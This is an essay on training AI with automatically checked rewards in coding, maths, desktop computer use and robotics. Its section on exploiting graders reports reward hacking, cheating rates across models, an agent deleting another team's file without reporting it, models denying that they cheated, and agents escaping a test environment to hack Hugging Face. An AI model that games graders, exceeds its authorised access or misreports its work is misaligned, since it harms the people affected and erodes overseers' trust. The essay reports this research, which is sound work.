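Language models first learned to write code and mathematics from human records, just as they learned English. Running code can show whether a model's own bug fix works, which a record of someone else's fix cannot. Since 2024, developers have used automatic checks like this to train models on a large scale.

### One training step on a coding task

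Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes whenever a customer applies a discount code to an empty basket. A programmer has already fixed the bug, so a developer can take the code as it stood just before the fix and turn it into a training task. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The environment starts eight identical copies of the repository, each with its own operating system and tools.
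2. In each copy, the model gets the same instruction, to stop the crash. It reads files, edits them and runs the program until it decides it has finished.
3. The grader runs two sets of tests. Those that failed before the fix should now pass, and those that already passed should still pass. An attempt scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if not.
4. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
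5. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the strength of the push for attempt *i* is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ s

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a push of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same push, even if the model used it to open the wrong file. Useless steps appear in both failures and successes, so their pushes roughly cancel over many tasks.

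The formula also shows why a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Every score equals the average, so every push is zero. A task that nobody solves may also be impossible, for instance because the tests check for something the instruction doesn't mention. One founder told Barber and Denain that a 0% pass rate was acceptable only if a person had solved the task without seeing the answer.

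Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by writing 400 environments that generate problems and make them harder over time. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers. Once the model gets at least 90% of the longest lists right, the program adds longer ones.

They tried this on a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of training on one type of AI chip. Training in the new environments raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. More of the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing. Both runs used the same model and tests, so the larger gain came from better practice material. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from adjusting the difficulty and how much from having 400 new kinds of problem.

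### Mathematics: answer keys and proof checkers

A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no repository. The model might have to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 7. It makes eight attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, 128. The rest of the step is the same as for code. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches 128 through two errors that cancel out is still marked correct.

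Sometimes a program can also produce the correct answers. One environment in *RLVE* creates integration problems by starting from the answer. It might pick x² sin x, differentiate it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and ask the model to integrate the result. The program never has to solve an integral, so in principle it can set problems that its makers couldn't solve.

Many results in research mathematics are proofs, which can't be graded with an answer key but can be checked by Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. For example, the grader might state in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the model would supply the argument: if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*). Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. If the model writes 2(*m* + *n* + 1) instead, Lean rejects the proof and identifies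 the faulty line.

Lean also lets an author write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, so the grader has to reject proofs that contain it. Lean can't verify that the formal statement means the same thing as the question the mathematician had in mind, so someone still has to check the translation.

### What developers built first

Drawing on interviews published in January 2026, Barber and Denain trace the boom in training environments to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Environments for office software, which take more effort to build, came later.

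But developers considered more than how easily a task could be checked. Some interviewees thought mathematics was becoming less of a priority by then, because practising it did less to improve a model's other skills. Coding remained in demand partly because the market for it is large.

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work in both coding and mathematics. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review this work, so people still do some of the checking that tests can't. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers.

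On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

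That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without such code. If they are mostly right, a model can solve a problem without a program checking its work. But it may still have needed automatic checks to learn, just as a student who has had years of homework marked can go on to solve problems that nobody has marked. The code may also be missing because Lean's library still lacks many of the definitions that research papers rely on.

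Models became good at mathematics after a great deal of practice with automatic grading, and some of that skill carried over to problems that can't be graded automatically. How far it carries over is harder to measure, because a person has to read the answers to those problems.

### Computer use as a test

Most adults can crop a picture or fill in an online form without training. In 2024, language models that could already write working programs mostly failed at such tasks.

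A desktop is also slower to practise on than a code repository. It usually runs in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. Like a simulated game, it can be reset to exactly the same state, but documents and web pages take about as long to open as they do on any other computer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) mentions an office program that took a minute to open the first time, until the team fixed it.

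The best-known test of these skills is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released with 369 tasks in ordinary applications. A configuration file sets the virtual machine's starting state. The agent looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, then a script checks the result, such as the contents of a saved file. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The models mainly struggled to find the right place to click and to understand how the applications worked.

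At first, running the whole OSWorld test took more than ten hours. Its developer, XLANG Lab, then moved it from single machines to Amazon's cloud, where 50 environments could run at once. Split among them, ten hours of work takes about 12 minutes. Each attempt still took as long as before, and the speedup came from running many at once, as with the consoles that trained Gran Turismo Sophy.

Making the grading reliable took more work. The team had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but users still reported about 300 problems, and fixing them took around ten people two months. One script marked correct work as wrong because the instruction to double-space two paragraphs didn't cover the empty line between them. Another task became impossible when a website removed the download button it depended on, and some sites blocked the agents as robots.

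The website replicas described earlier, which developers bought in large numbers, avoid most of this. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach, in which an agent works with a saved snapshot of a real database instead of making paid requests to a live service. Software companies have also started to help. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a project with a maker of contract software to turn real contracting work into training tasks.

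Scores rose quickly over the same period. The later figures here come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the results that XLANG Lab has verified.

| Date | System | Tasks completed | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at release | 12.2% | Original version of the tasks |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | |
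| December 2025 | Agent S3 | 72.6% | Chooses among ten attempts |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Specialised in computer use |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Can also act by running code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | |

Single models passed the human figure in April 2026. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the human figure comes from the original tasks and people might score higher on the repaired ones.

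### What caused the rise?

Scores on desktop tasks rose about sevenfold between 2024 and 2026. Practising on desktops became much easier over that period, while desktops themselves didn't become any simpler, so the timing fits the feedback explanation.

Other things changed too. In July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of recorded human computer use, which models can learn from without practising themselves. General models also improved without training aimed at desktops. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% when allowed up to 100 steps, compared with about 5% for the older GPT-4o.

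Holo3, a small model built for computer use, is better evidence that targeted training helped, because it beat a much larger general model released around the same time by seven percentage points. But its place on the leaderboard doesn't show whether it learned mostly from practice or from recordings. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same model with equal compute and let only one practise on desktops.

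The order of arrival doesn't show which explanation is right either, because both predict that computer use would come after code. Moravec's reasoning predicts this because computer use depends on sight, an old and highly evolved skill, and the feedback explanation does because virtual machines are slow and graders are hard to write.

There is also some doubt about what the scores measure. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), an opinion piece from a company in the field, argues that agents mostly work around the graphical interface. The highest-scoring system in the table can indeed run code directly. Claude Fable 5 could not and still reached 86.0%, although a model with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands.

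### Longer tasks

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim, and another is to fill in a visa application. Snorkel AI (2026), which supported the work, reports that the tasks use 31 websites that the testers host. The best system at release completed 20.6% of the tasks.

A script checks about 27 points per task, as Epoch AI explains. The stricter score counts only tasks in which every check passes, while the partial score is the average share of checks passed. The two can be far apart. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% on the strict score and 66.9% on the partial one. On the tasks it didn't finish, it therefore passed about half of the checks on average:

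(66.9 − 32.0) ÷ (100 − 32.0) = 51%

Anthropic reported 41.7% on the strict score for Claude Fable 5.1, but it had changed some of the tasks and the grading. Partial scores have risen further, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 89.3% on a subset of version 2.1 that needs no internet access. A high partial score can still mean a lot of unfinished work, since an expense claim with one wrong figure may be useless.

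Length alone could account for most of the drop from the first OSWorld to the second. Claude Opus 5 completed 83.4% of the first test's tasks, which took agents about 30 actions each. If a single slip ruins a task, that implies a success rate of 99.4% per action. The new tasks take about 318 actions:

0.994³¹⁸ ≈ 15%

In an independent run by Snorkel AI, Opus 5 completed 31% of the new tasks, twice this crude estimate, presumably because agents can notice and undo some mistakes. So scores could be much lower on these tasks even if no individual action is harder.

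Longer tasks also make practice slower. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for an earlier model. At that speed, a group of 64 attempts would use 43 hours of virtual machine time to produce a single comparison. Grading each of the 27 points separately helps because two failed attempts can still get different scores, which gives the model something to learn from. Both explanations predict worse results on longer tasks, so OSWorld 2.0 results can't show which is right.

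### Code that passes the tests but isn't good

Tests check only what their writers thought of. One way to stop a shop's checkout program from crashing on an empty basket is to make it ignore every error. The program then also ignores failed payments, and the shop sends out goods that nobody has paid for. Unless a test covers failed payments, this fix scores the same as a careful one, and training makes both more likely. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the tests, although some reflect better engineering decisions.

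FrontierCode, a test of coding agents, combines hidden tests with written quality criteria and checks for known bad habits (Digital Applied, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the benchmark's hardest set in June 2026, and Anthropic reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version in November. These scores are far below the same models' scores on many tests with simpler grading.

Work outside software shows a similar gap. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. None met the standard it expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

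### Exploiting the grader

A model can also get a high score without doing the task, which developers call *reward hacking*. In a code repository, it might find the real fix in the project's later history and copy it. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that preventing this was their top priority and took many rounds of testing.

Training reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve honestly, because the training push is larger when success is rare. If 63 of 64 attempts at a hard task fail and the other passes by copying the fix, the average score is 0.016 and the standard deviation is 0.124. The formula then gives the exploit a push of +7.9, compared with +1.73 for each honest success in the earlier example.

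In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

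The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
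| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates differ nearly eightyfold, and all of these developers use reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But a low rate on 25 scenarios doesn't mean a model never cheats. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The two tests used different tasks, and most of the models in Gray Swan's table are newer than the five the institute tested.

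Cheating can do damage beyond the task. That same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the incident. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. InternetUA also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

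### Grading with rubrics

A test suite can't measure whether a presentation is persuasive. For tasks like this, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model apply it. A rubric for a sales presentation might give 2 points for the correct revenue figure, 1 for staying under ten slides and 3 for a recommendation that follows from the data. A presentation that meets only the first two criteria gets 3 points out of 6. Developers can use this score in training the same way they use test results.

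The grading model can make mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them. Huang and colleagues reviewed methods that score individual steps and reported weaker results in creative writing than in coding. They also found that trivial patterns could earn high scores and that many grading models gave scores that were too high.

People can make such a grader more reliable by checking its judgements, but this takes a lot of work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used language models to grade over 2,800 intermediate goals in about 300 desktop tasks, and based the grading on more than 67,000 human annotations, or over 200 per task. The grades show where an agent went wrong, such as a misplaced click or a typing error, which a check of the final file can't do. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% under this system, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

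When good examples are easier to get than a reliable grader, developers can instead train the model to imitate examples, and one good example per task is enough.

A rubric can also miss what people value. Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2 reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons of models' work, for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same rubric scores, 61.5% and 61.2%. Their Elo ratings are 1669 and 1800, so Opus 5.5 should win about 68% of direct comparisons. A developer who trained only on the rubric would have no reason to prefer the work that usually wins.

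## Robots: why walking came before handling objects

A model learning to code can practise on thousands of exact copies of a code repository, but a robot training on a computer has to use a simulation that only approximates a real kitchen. Fairly simple simulations work well enough for walking that robots trained in them can climb real stairs. Such simulations work much less well for handling objects, and practising with real objects is slow and breaks robots.

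### Fidelity and the reality gap

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator matches the real environment in the ways that matter for the task. A chess simulator has perfect fidelity because the rules fully define the game. A robot simulator calculates forces and movements in small time steps and leaves out a great deal. A program that relies on something the simulator gets wrong will do well in simulation and fail on the robot. Roboticists call this mismatch the *reality gap*.

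The amount of fidelity a task needs depends largely on what the robot touches. A foot stays put on the ground as long as:

sideways force ÷ downward force < μ

The coefficient of friction, μ, measures how well two surfaces grip each other. If a walking robot's feet push sideways with 30% of the downward force, the step works equally well whether μ is 0.5 or 1.2, so the robot can learn to walk in a simulator that gets friction badly wrong.

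Fingers have less room for error. To hold a glass of mass *m* between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least:

F = mg ÷ 2μ

where *g* is the strength of gravity. For a 300-gram glass, that is 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, and 7.4 newtons if water lowers μ to 0.2. A robot that learned the gentler grip will drop the wet glass, and one that always uses the firmer grip may crush a paper cup. Turning a pen between the fingers is harder still to simulate, because the pen has to slip by the right amount and the friction matters throughout. Cloth and rubber fingertips also change shape when something presses on them.

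The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each attempt, the simulator picks new values for friction, mass and other settings, and training selects the behaviour that scores best on average across all of them. The real world then only has to resemble something in that range. In the glass example, averaging favours the firm grip. The method gives up some precision for reliability, which suits walking better than handling objects.

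### Learning to walk in twenty minutes

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal as follows:

1. The simulator places 4,096 copies of the robot on patches of flat ground, slopes, rough ground, obstacles and stairs, and gives each a direction and speed.
2. Fifty times a second, a neural network takes in each copy's speed, its joint positions and 108 measurements of the ground around it, and chooses new target positions for the joints.
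3. The grader rewards a copy for moving at the right speed and takes off points for jerky movements, strained motors and collisions.
4. After 24 moves by every copy, or about half a second of walking, training updates the network.
5. A copy that crosses its patch starts the next attempt on harder ground, with stairs rising from 5 to 20 centimetres. One that covers less than half the required distance goes back to easier ground.

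The researchers repeated the update 1,500 times, using 98,304 moves each time. At 0.02 seconds per move, that is about 34 days of walking, and the training took under 20 minutes on one graphics card. The speedup came from running 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Each copy walked for only 12 minutes, so the simulator ran no faster than real time for any one robot. Training on flat ground alone took under four minutes.

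Simulating contacts took up much of the computing even here. To save time, the researchers simulated them only for the feet, shanks, knees and body. They varied friction between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed the robots every ten seconds. The springy motors were hard to model with equations, so a second neural network predicted their forces.

In simulation, the program climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. The real robot also went up and down stairs, but the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second because its map of the ground was imperfect.

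Walking came early partly because it is easy to simulate, but also because robots can learn basic walking in few attempts, even without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk in a modest number of trials. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) cut the time to 20 minutes of real practice.

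### A racing drone and 50 seconds of real flight

A racing drone doesn't need to touch anything, but at over 100 kilometres an hour the air is hard to model and the camera image blurs. To deal with this, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, corrected the simulator instead of randomising it. Their drone, Swift, first trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation. It then flew the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position.

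The researchers compared this flight with the simulator's predictions and added the errors to the simulator. For example, the corrected simulator estimated the error in the drone's acceleration at any moment by averaging the errors at the five most similar moments of the real flight. Swift then practised for another 20 million steps.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. Its best time was half a second faster than any human's. It also reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, an advantage that didn't come from training.

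In separate simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, neither a program trained without the correction nor one trained with domain randomisation could finish a lap. So a small amount of real data can help more than a lot of extra variety in training, at least when the simulator is already nearly right. However, the correction applied only to one drone on one track. Swift had also never learned to carry on after a crash, as human pilots could, and a change in lighting could have made its vision system fail.

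### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tried to apply to hands the approach others were using for legs. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues had a program use a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block to a series of target positions. The program earned points for turning the block towards the target and 5 more for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the block.

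The simulator treated the fingers and block as perfectly rigid, although real fingertips flatten. The researchers also ignored the hand's touch sensors because they couldn't simulate the readings well. Each fingertip sensor measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and that pressure also depended on the temperature and the weather. The program relied on cameras around the hand instead.

The program managed a median of 50 turns in a row in simulation, the most the test allowed, and 13 on the real hand. The researchers then trained other versions with less variety in the simulator and tried each ten times on the real hand.

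| What the simulator varied during training | Median turns on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical settings such as friction and mass | 2 |
| Everything except added effects such as delayed movements | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Results for the full version ranged from 1 to 50 turns, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be luck, though the difference between 13 and 0 is much less likely to be. The program also had a memory, which let it adapt to the object it was holding. After five seconds of simulated handling, its internal activity correctly indicated in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

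Randomisation greatly increased the practice required. In a fixed simulator, the program learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated experience. With everything varied, it needed about 100 years to reach the same level, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores. The researchers could not say exactly which physical conditions the real hand would encounter, so most of the practice prepared the program for conditions the hand never would.

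In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave the same kind of hand a much harder object. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the robot only had to learn the movements. Training began with a single simulator, and the range of settings widened as the learning program improved. Over several months, that program accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

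The best version solved a cube with built-in sensors in 20% of ten trials when the solution took 26 quarter turns, and in 60% when it took 15. With cameras alone, the rates were 0% and 20%. A version trained on hand-picked ranges of settings never got halfway through the longer sequence.

The researchers also retested the 2018 program on the updated hand, which differed slightly from the original. The program's median fell from 13 turns to 2 on the same task.

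OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. When this became public the next year, it told VentureBeat that other approaches, including reinforcement learning with human feedback, were producing faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, blamed a lack of data. That is what the feedback explanation would predict, but the decision to stop was a judgement about where to spend money and doesn't show that the hand would have succeeded with more data.

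### Can robots get enough data?

Since then, most robot companies have moved towards pretraining, the approach that worked for language. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang expect this to produce humanoids that can perform surgery or do housework within a few years. Many roboticists doubt that enough data exists.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg describes a "100,000-year data gap" between language models and robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he notes that language models could draw on the whole internet. Reading the 11.25 trillion words used to train Llama 3 at 240 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 89,000 years.

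Robot companies have far less data than this. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, cites press reports of collections containing 270,000 to over 500,000 hours of people working in wearable recording devices. Half a million hours is 57 years. But an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects contain different amounts of information, and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs. The 100,000-year figure therefore measures how much more text there is, and may be far from the amount robots need.

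Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and recording what they do. The talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) suggests using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough for businesses to buy, so that their work pays for the data. Pei cites a forecast that companies will ship 70,000 dexterous robot hands in 2026. If all of them recorded continuously, they would collect 100,000 years of data in about 17 months, although much of it would show the same few jobs. Goldberg is chief scientist of Ambi Robotics, so his proposal favours the kind of business he is in.

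Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, thinks the bigger problem is the kind of data. AI learned speech and vision from large collections of recordings, but there is no such tradition of recording touch (Fortune, 2025). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that billions of dollars of training will not make today's humanoids dexterous. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, while Huang had called it a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

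### What a video leaves out

The internet has an enormous number of videos of people cooking, cleaning and repairing things, but they are less useful for training robots than text is for training language models. A language model has to produce the next word, and text contains that word. A robot has to produce commands for its motors, and a video of someone opening a jar shows the person's movements but contains no motor commands.

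A developer can try to estimate where the fingers are in each frame and convert that into positions for the robot's joints. But the object often hides the fingers, and the robot's hand has a different shape. Force is harder to recover, because someone holding a dry glass with 2.9 newtons looks much the same as someone holding a wet one with 7.4. A robot that uses the lighter grip on the wet glass will drop it.

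Pei reports that in a project called Liber-0, 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves that measure hand movements directly were more useful for training than 2 million hours of web video, when all later training was the same. Each hour of glove recordings was therefore more useful than 200 hours of video. In another project, DexWild, training on five parts human data to one part robot data gave worse results than a two-to-one mix, so even good human recordings could not fully replace the robot's own.

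The optimists' best evidence comes from recordings that include the actions. The company Generalist AI has people do everyday work with a pair of handheld grippers, which record movements that a robot with similar grippers can copy. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that robots succeeded more often as the amount of this pretraining increased, with only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks being tested. On another set of tasks, robots without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average. The Robot Report puts the success rates of two successive pretrained models at 64% and 99%.

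This weakens the claim that robots need a lot of touch data to become skilled. But a two-fingered gripper avoids much of what makes a human hand hard to control. The jump from 64% to 99% also involved a newer model, so more data may not explain all of it.

### What robots could handle by autumn 2026

Generalist's next model learned from far less new data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a test with ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The robot succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations. In the cost model, pretraining has cut *N*, the number of attempts needed for each new task, to about 50.

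Skills have also begun to carry over between robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no examples of those arms folding anything. It did as well as experienced human operators controlling the arms for the first time. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that had barely appeared in its training data. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

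Google DeepMind has shown five-fingered hands with 22 joints tying a rubbish bag and unscrewing a light bulb, according to IT Brief UK. Obtaining such hands used to be a major obstacle. According to Pei, the type of hand OpenAI used costs over $100,000, while a 22-joint hand now sells for about $6,500. Cheaper hands make practice on real robots more affordable, and developers are doing more of it. Physical Intelligence lists a method from March 2026 that speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of practice on the robot itself.

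Robots still struggle with long jobs in unfamiliar homes. Figure's humanoids finished 56% of such jobs this autumn, and Pei found little evidence about how reliably dexterous hands work over long periods. More varied training data seems to help. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 followed instructions correctly 86% of the time, but only 66% when it was trained without recordings made by other robots in many different homes.

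### Learned simulators and self-driving cars

Engineers can also build a simulator by training a model on recordings until it can predict what a camera would see next after a given action. With this *learned simulator*, or world model, nobody has to write equations for cloth or rain.

The most developed example is for driving. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a huge variety of videos, to produce the camera images and laser measurements that a self-driving car receives. Engineers can replay a real drive and have the car turn where it originally went straight. They can also simulate events the cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions of miles in simulation.

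Driving suits this method for the same reason that drone racing suited an ordinary simulator. A car should touch only the road, so most of what matters is how things look and move, which video records. Driving also has far more real data. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 200 million miles of driving is 10 million hours, or 20 times the half-million hours of wearable recordings.

A simulated scene can look convincing and still be wrong. Waymo can compare simulated traffic with the traffic its cars encounter every day, but it has no record of how an elephant reacts to one of its cars. The problem is more basic for handling objects, because video doesn't record force. A simulator trained on video might show a glass staying in the robot's fingers when a real one would slip.

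Robot developers already use learned simulators for less demanding jobs. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can use one to generate a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, which the robot then tries to match. Developers have used ordinary simulators in a similar way. Generalist AI showed its robot a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, and the robot copied it with real objects, although its pretraining included no simulated data. The simulator only had to show what to do, because the robot had already learned how objects behave.

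### Expensive feedback or a hard task?

OpenAI's first robot-hand experiment is the best evidence for the feedback explanation. The same program turned a block 50 times in simulation and 13 times in reality. It had mastered the task in simulation, where feedback was plentiful and accurate, and most of its failures on the real hand came from differences between simulation and reality. With a ball, the researchers couldn't get more than a few turns in a row, perhaps because they had not varied the simulation settings that control rolling.

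But the amounts of practice suggest that handling objects is also harder to learn than walking. The last column below uses the earlier illustrative price of $20 per robot-hour and ignores breakages.

| Skill | Practice in simulation | Cost of the same hours on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on rough ground and stairs | 34 days | $16,000 |
| Turning a block, fixed simulator | 3 years | $530,000 |
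| Turning a block, varied simulator | 100 years | $18 million |
| Rubik's cube, varied simulator | 13,000 years | $2.3 billion |

Turning one block in a simulator with fixed settings took about 32 times as much practice as walking over varied ground, even though simulated feedback was available for both. When the simulator's settings varied, turning the block took about 1,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different simulators and stopped training at different standards. Still, those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially since real robots have learned to walk in minutes.

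The table also shows how the two causes compound each other. The 97 extra years of practice with the block were needed only because the simulator was inaccurate. Training on real hands would have taken just 3 years of practice, which 100 hands could complete in 11 days if they didn't break. But OpenAI's hands broke so often that repairs were one of the project's main problems. Poor simulators and fragile hardware affect a skill that takes many attempts to learn far more than one that takes few.

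Walking had both advantages, so its coming first can't show which mattered more, but a test run entirely in simulation could. Researchers would train the same type of learner to walk over varied ground and to do chores in thousands of simulated homes, then test it in new homes in the same simulator. There would be no reality gap, and feedback would be equally easy to get for both skills. If the chores took roughly as much practice as walking, the real-world delay would be mostly due to the difficulty of getting feedback. If they took thousands of times more practice, or the learner never mastered them, handling objects would be intrinsically hard.

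The simulated homes would need to model cloth, liquids and touch, or the chores would be easier than real ones. They would not have to match any real home exactly, because the robot would never leave the simulator. That makes them easier to build than simulators for training real robots.

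## Does the cost of feedback explain the order better than difficulty does?

The case for feedback cost rests on four premises:

1. A capability arrives when developers can afford enough practice at it.
2. Feedback cost varied more between kinds of task than the number of attempts needed.
3. Measures of difficulty that don't depend on the arrival dates predict the order less well than feedback cost does.
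4. No third factor explains both the feedback costs and the dates.

There is a serious objection to each premise, and only a weaker version of the argument is defensible. The cost of feedback explains the broad order, from board games to household work, but it explains little of the order within each group. Tasks with costly feedback may also be harder to learn.

### The same game with less practice

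One way to test the first premise is to keep the task the same and cut the practice. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, who forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. One milestone was a program that could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The survey put that number at about 50,000 for Lee Sedol, compared with perhaps 100 million for AlphaGo. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened, but the median forecast for beating the best players with about 2,000 times fewer games was 17.6 years, or around 2034.

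That is only opinion, but the early results are consistent with it. Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that no program had met this one. No program had beaten human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play either, although DeepMind's program had beaten professional testers at 47% of them after hundreds of hours.

Language models also improved when they got more practice. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes training on automatically checked rewards as the major new stage of 2025. Models that practised on mathematics and coding puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how. Language models achieved gold-medal scores in contest mathematics the same year.

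The main objection is that developers often had plenty of practice material and still had to wait for the capabilities. In 2020, some researchers argued that environments weren't holding the field back. Developers already had a correct Go simulator and dozens of Atari games that no single program had mastered, and GPT-3's training ended before covering all of its text once. On this view, progress depended on computing power and better methods.

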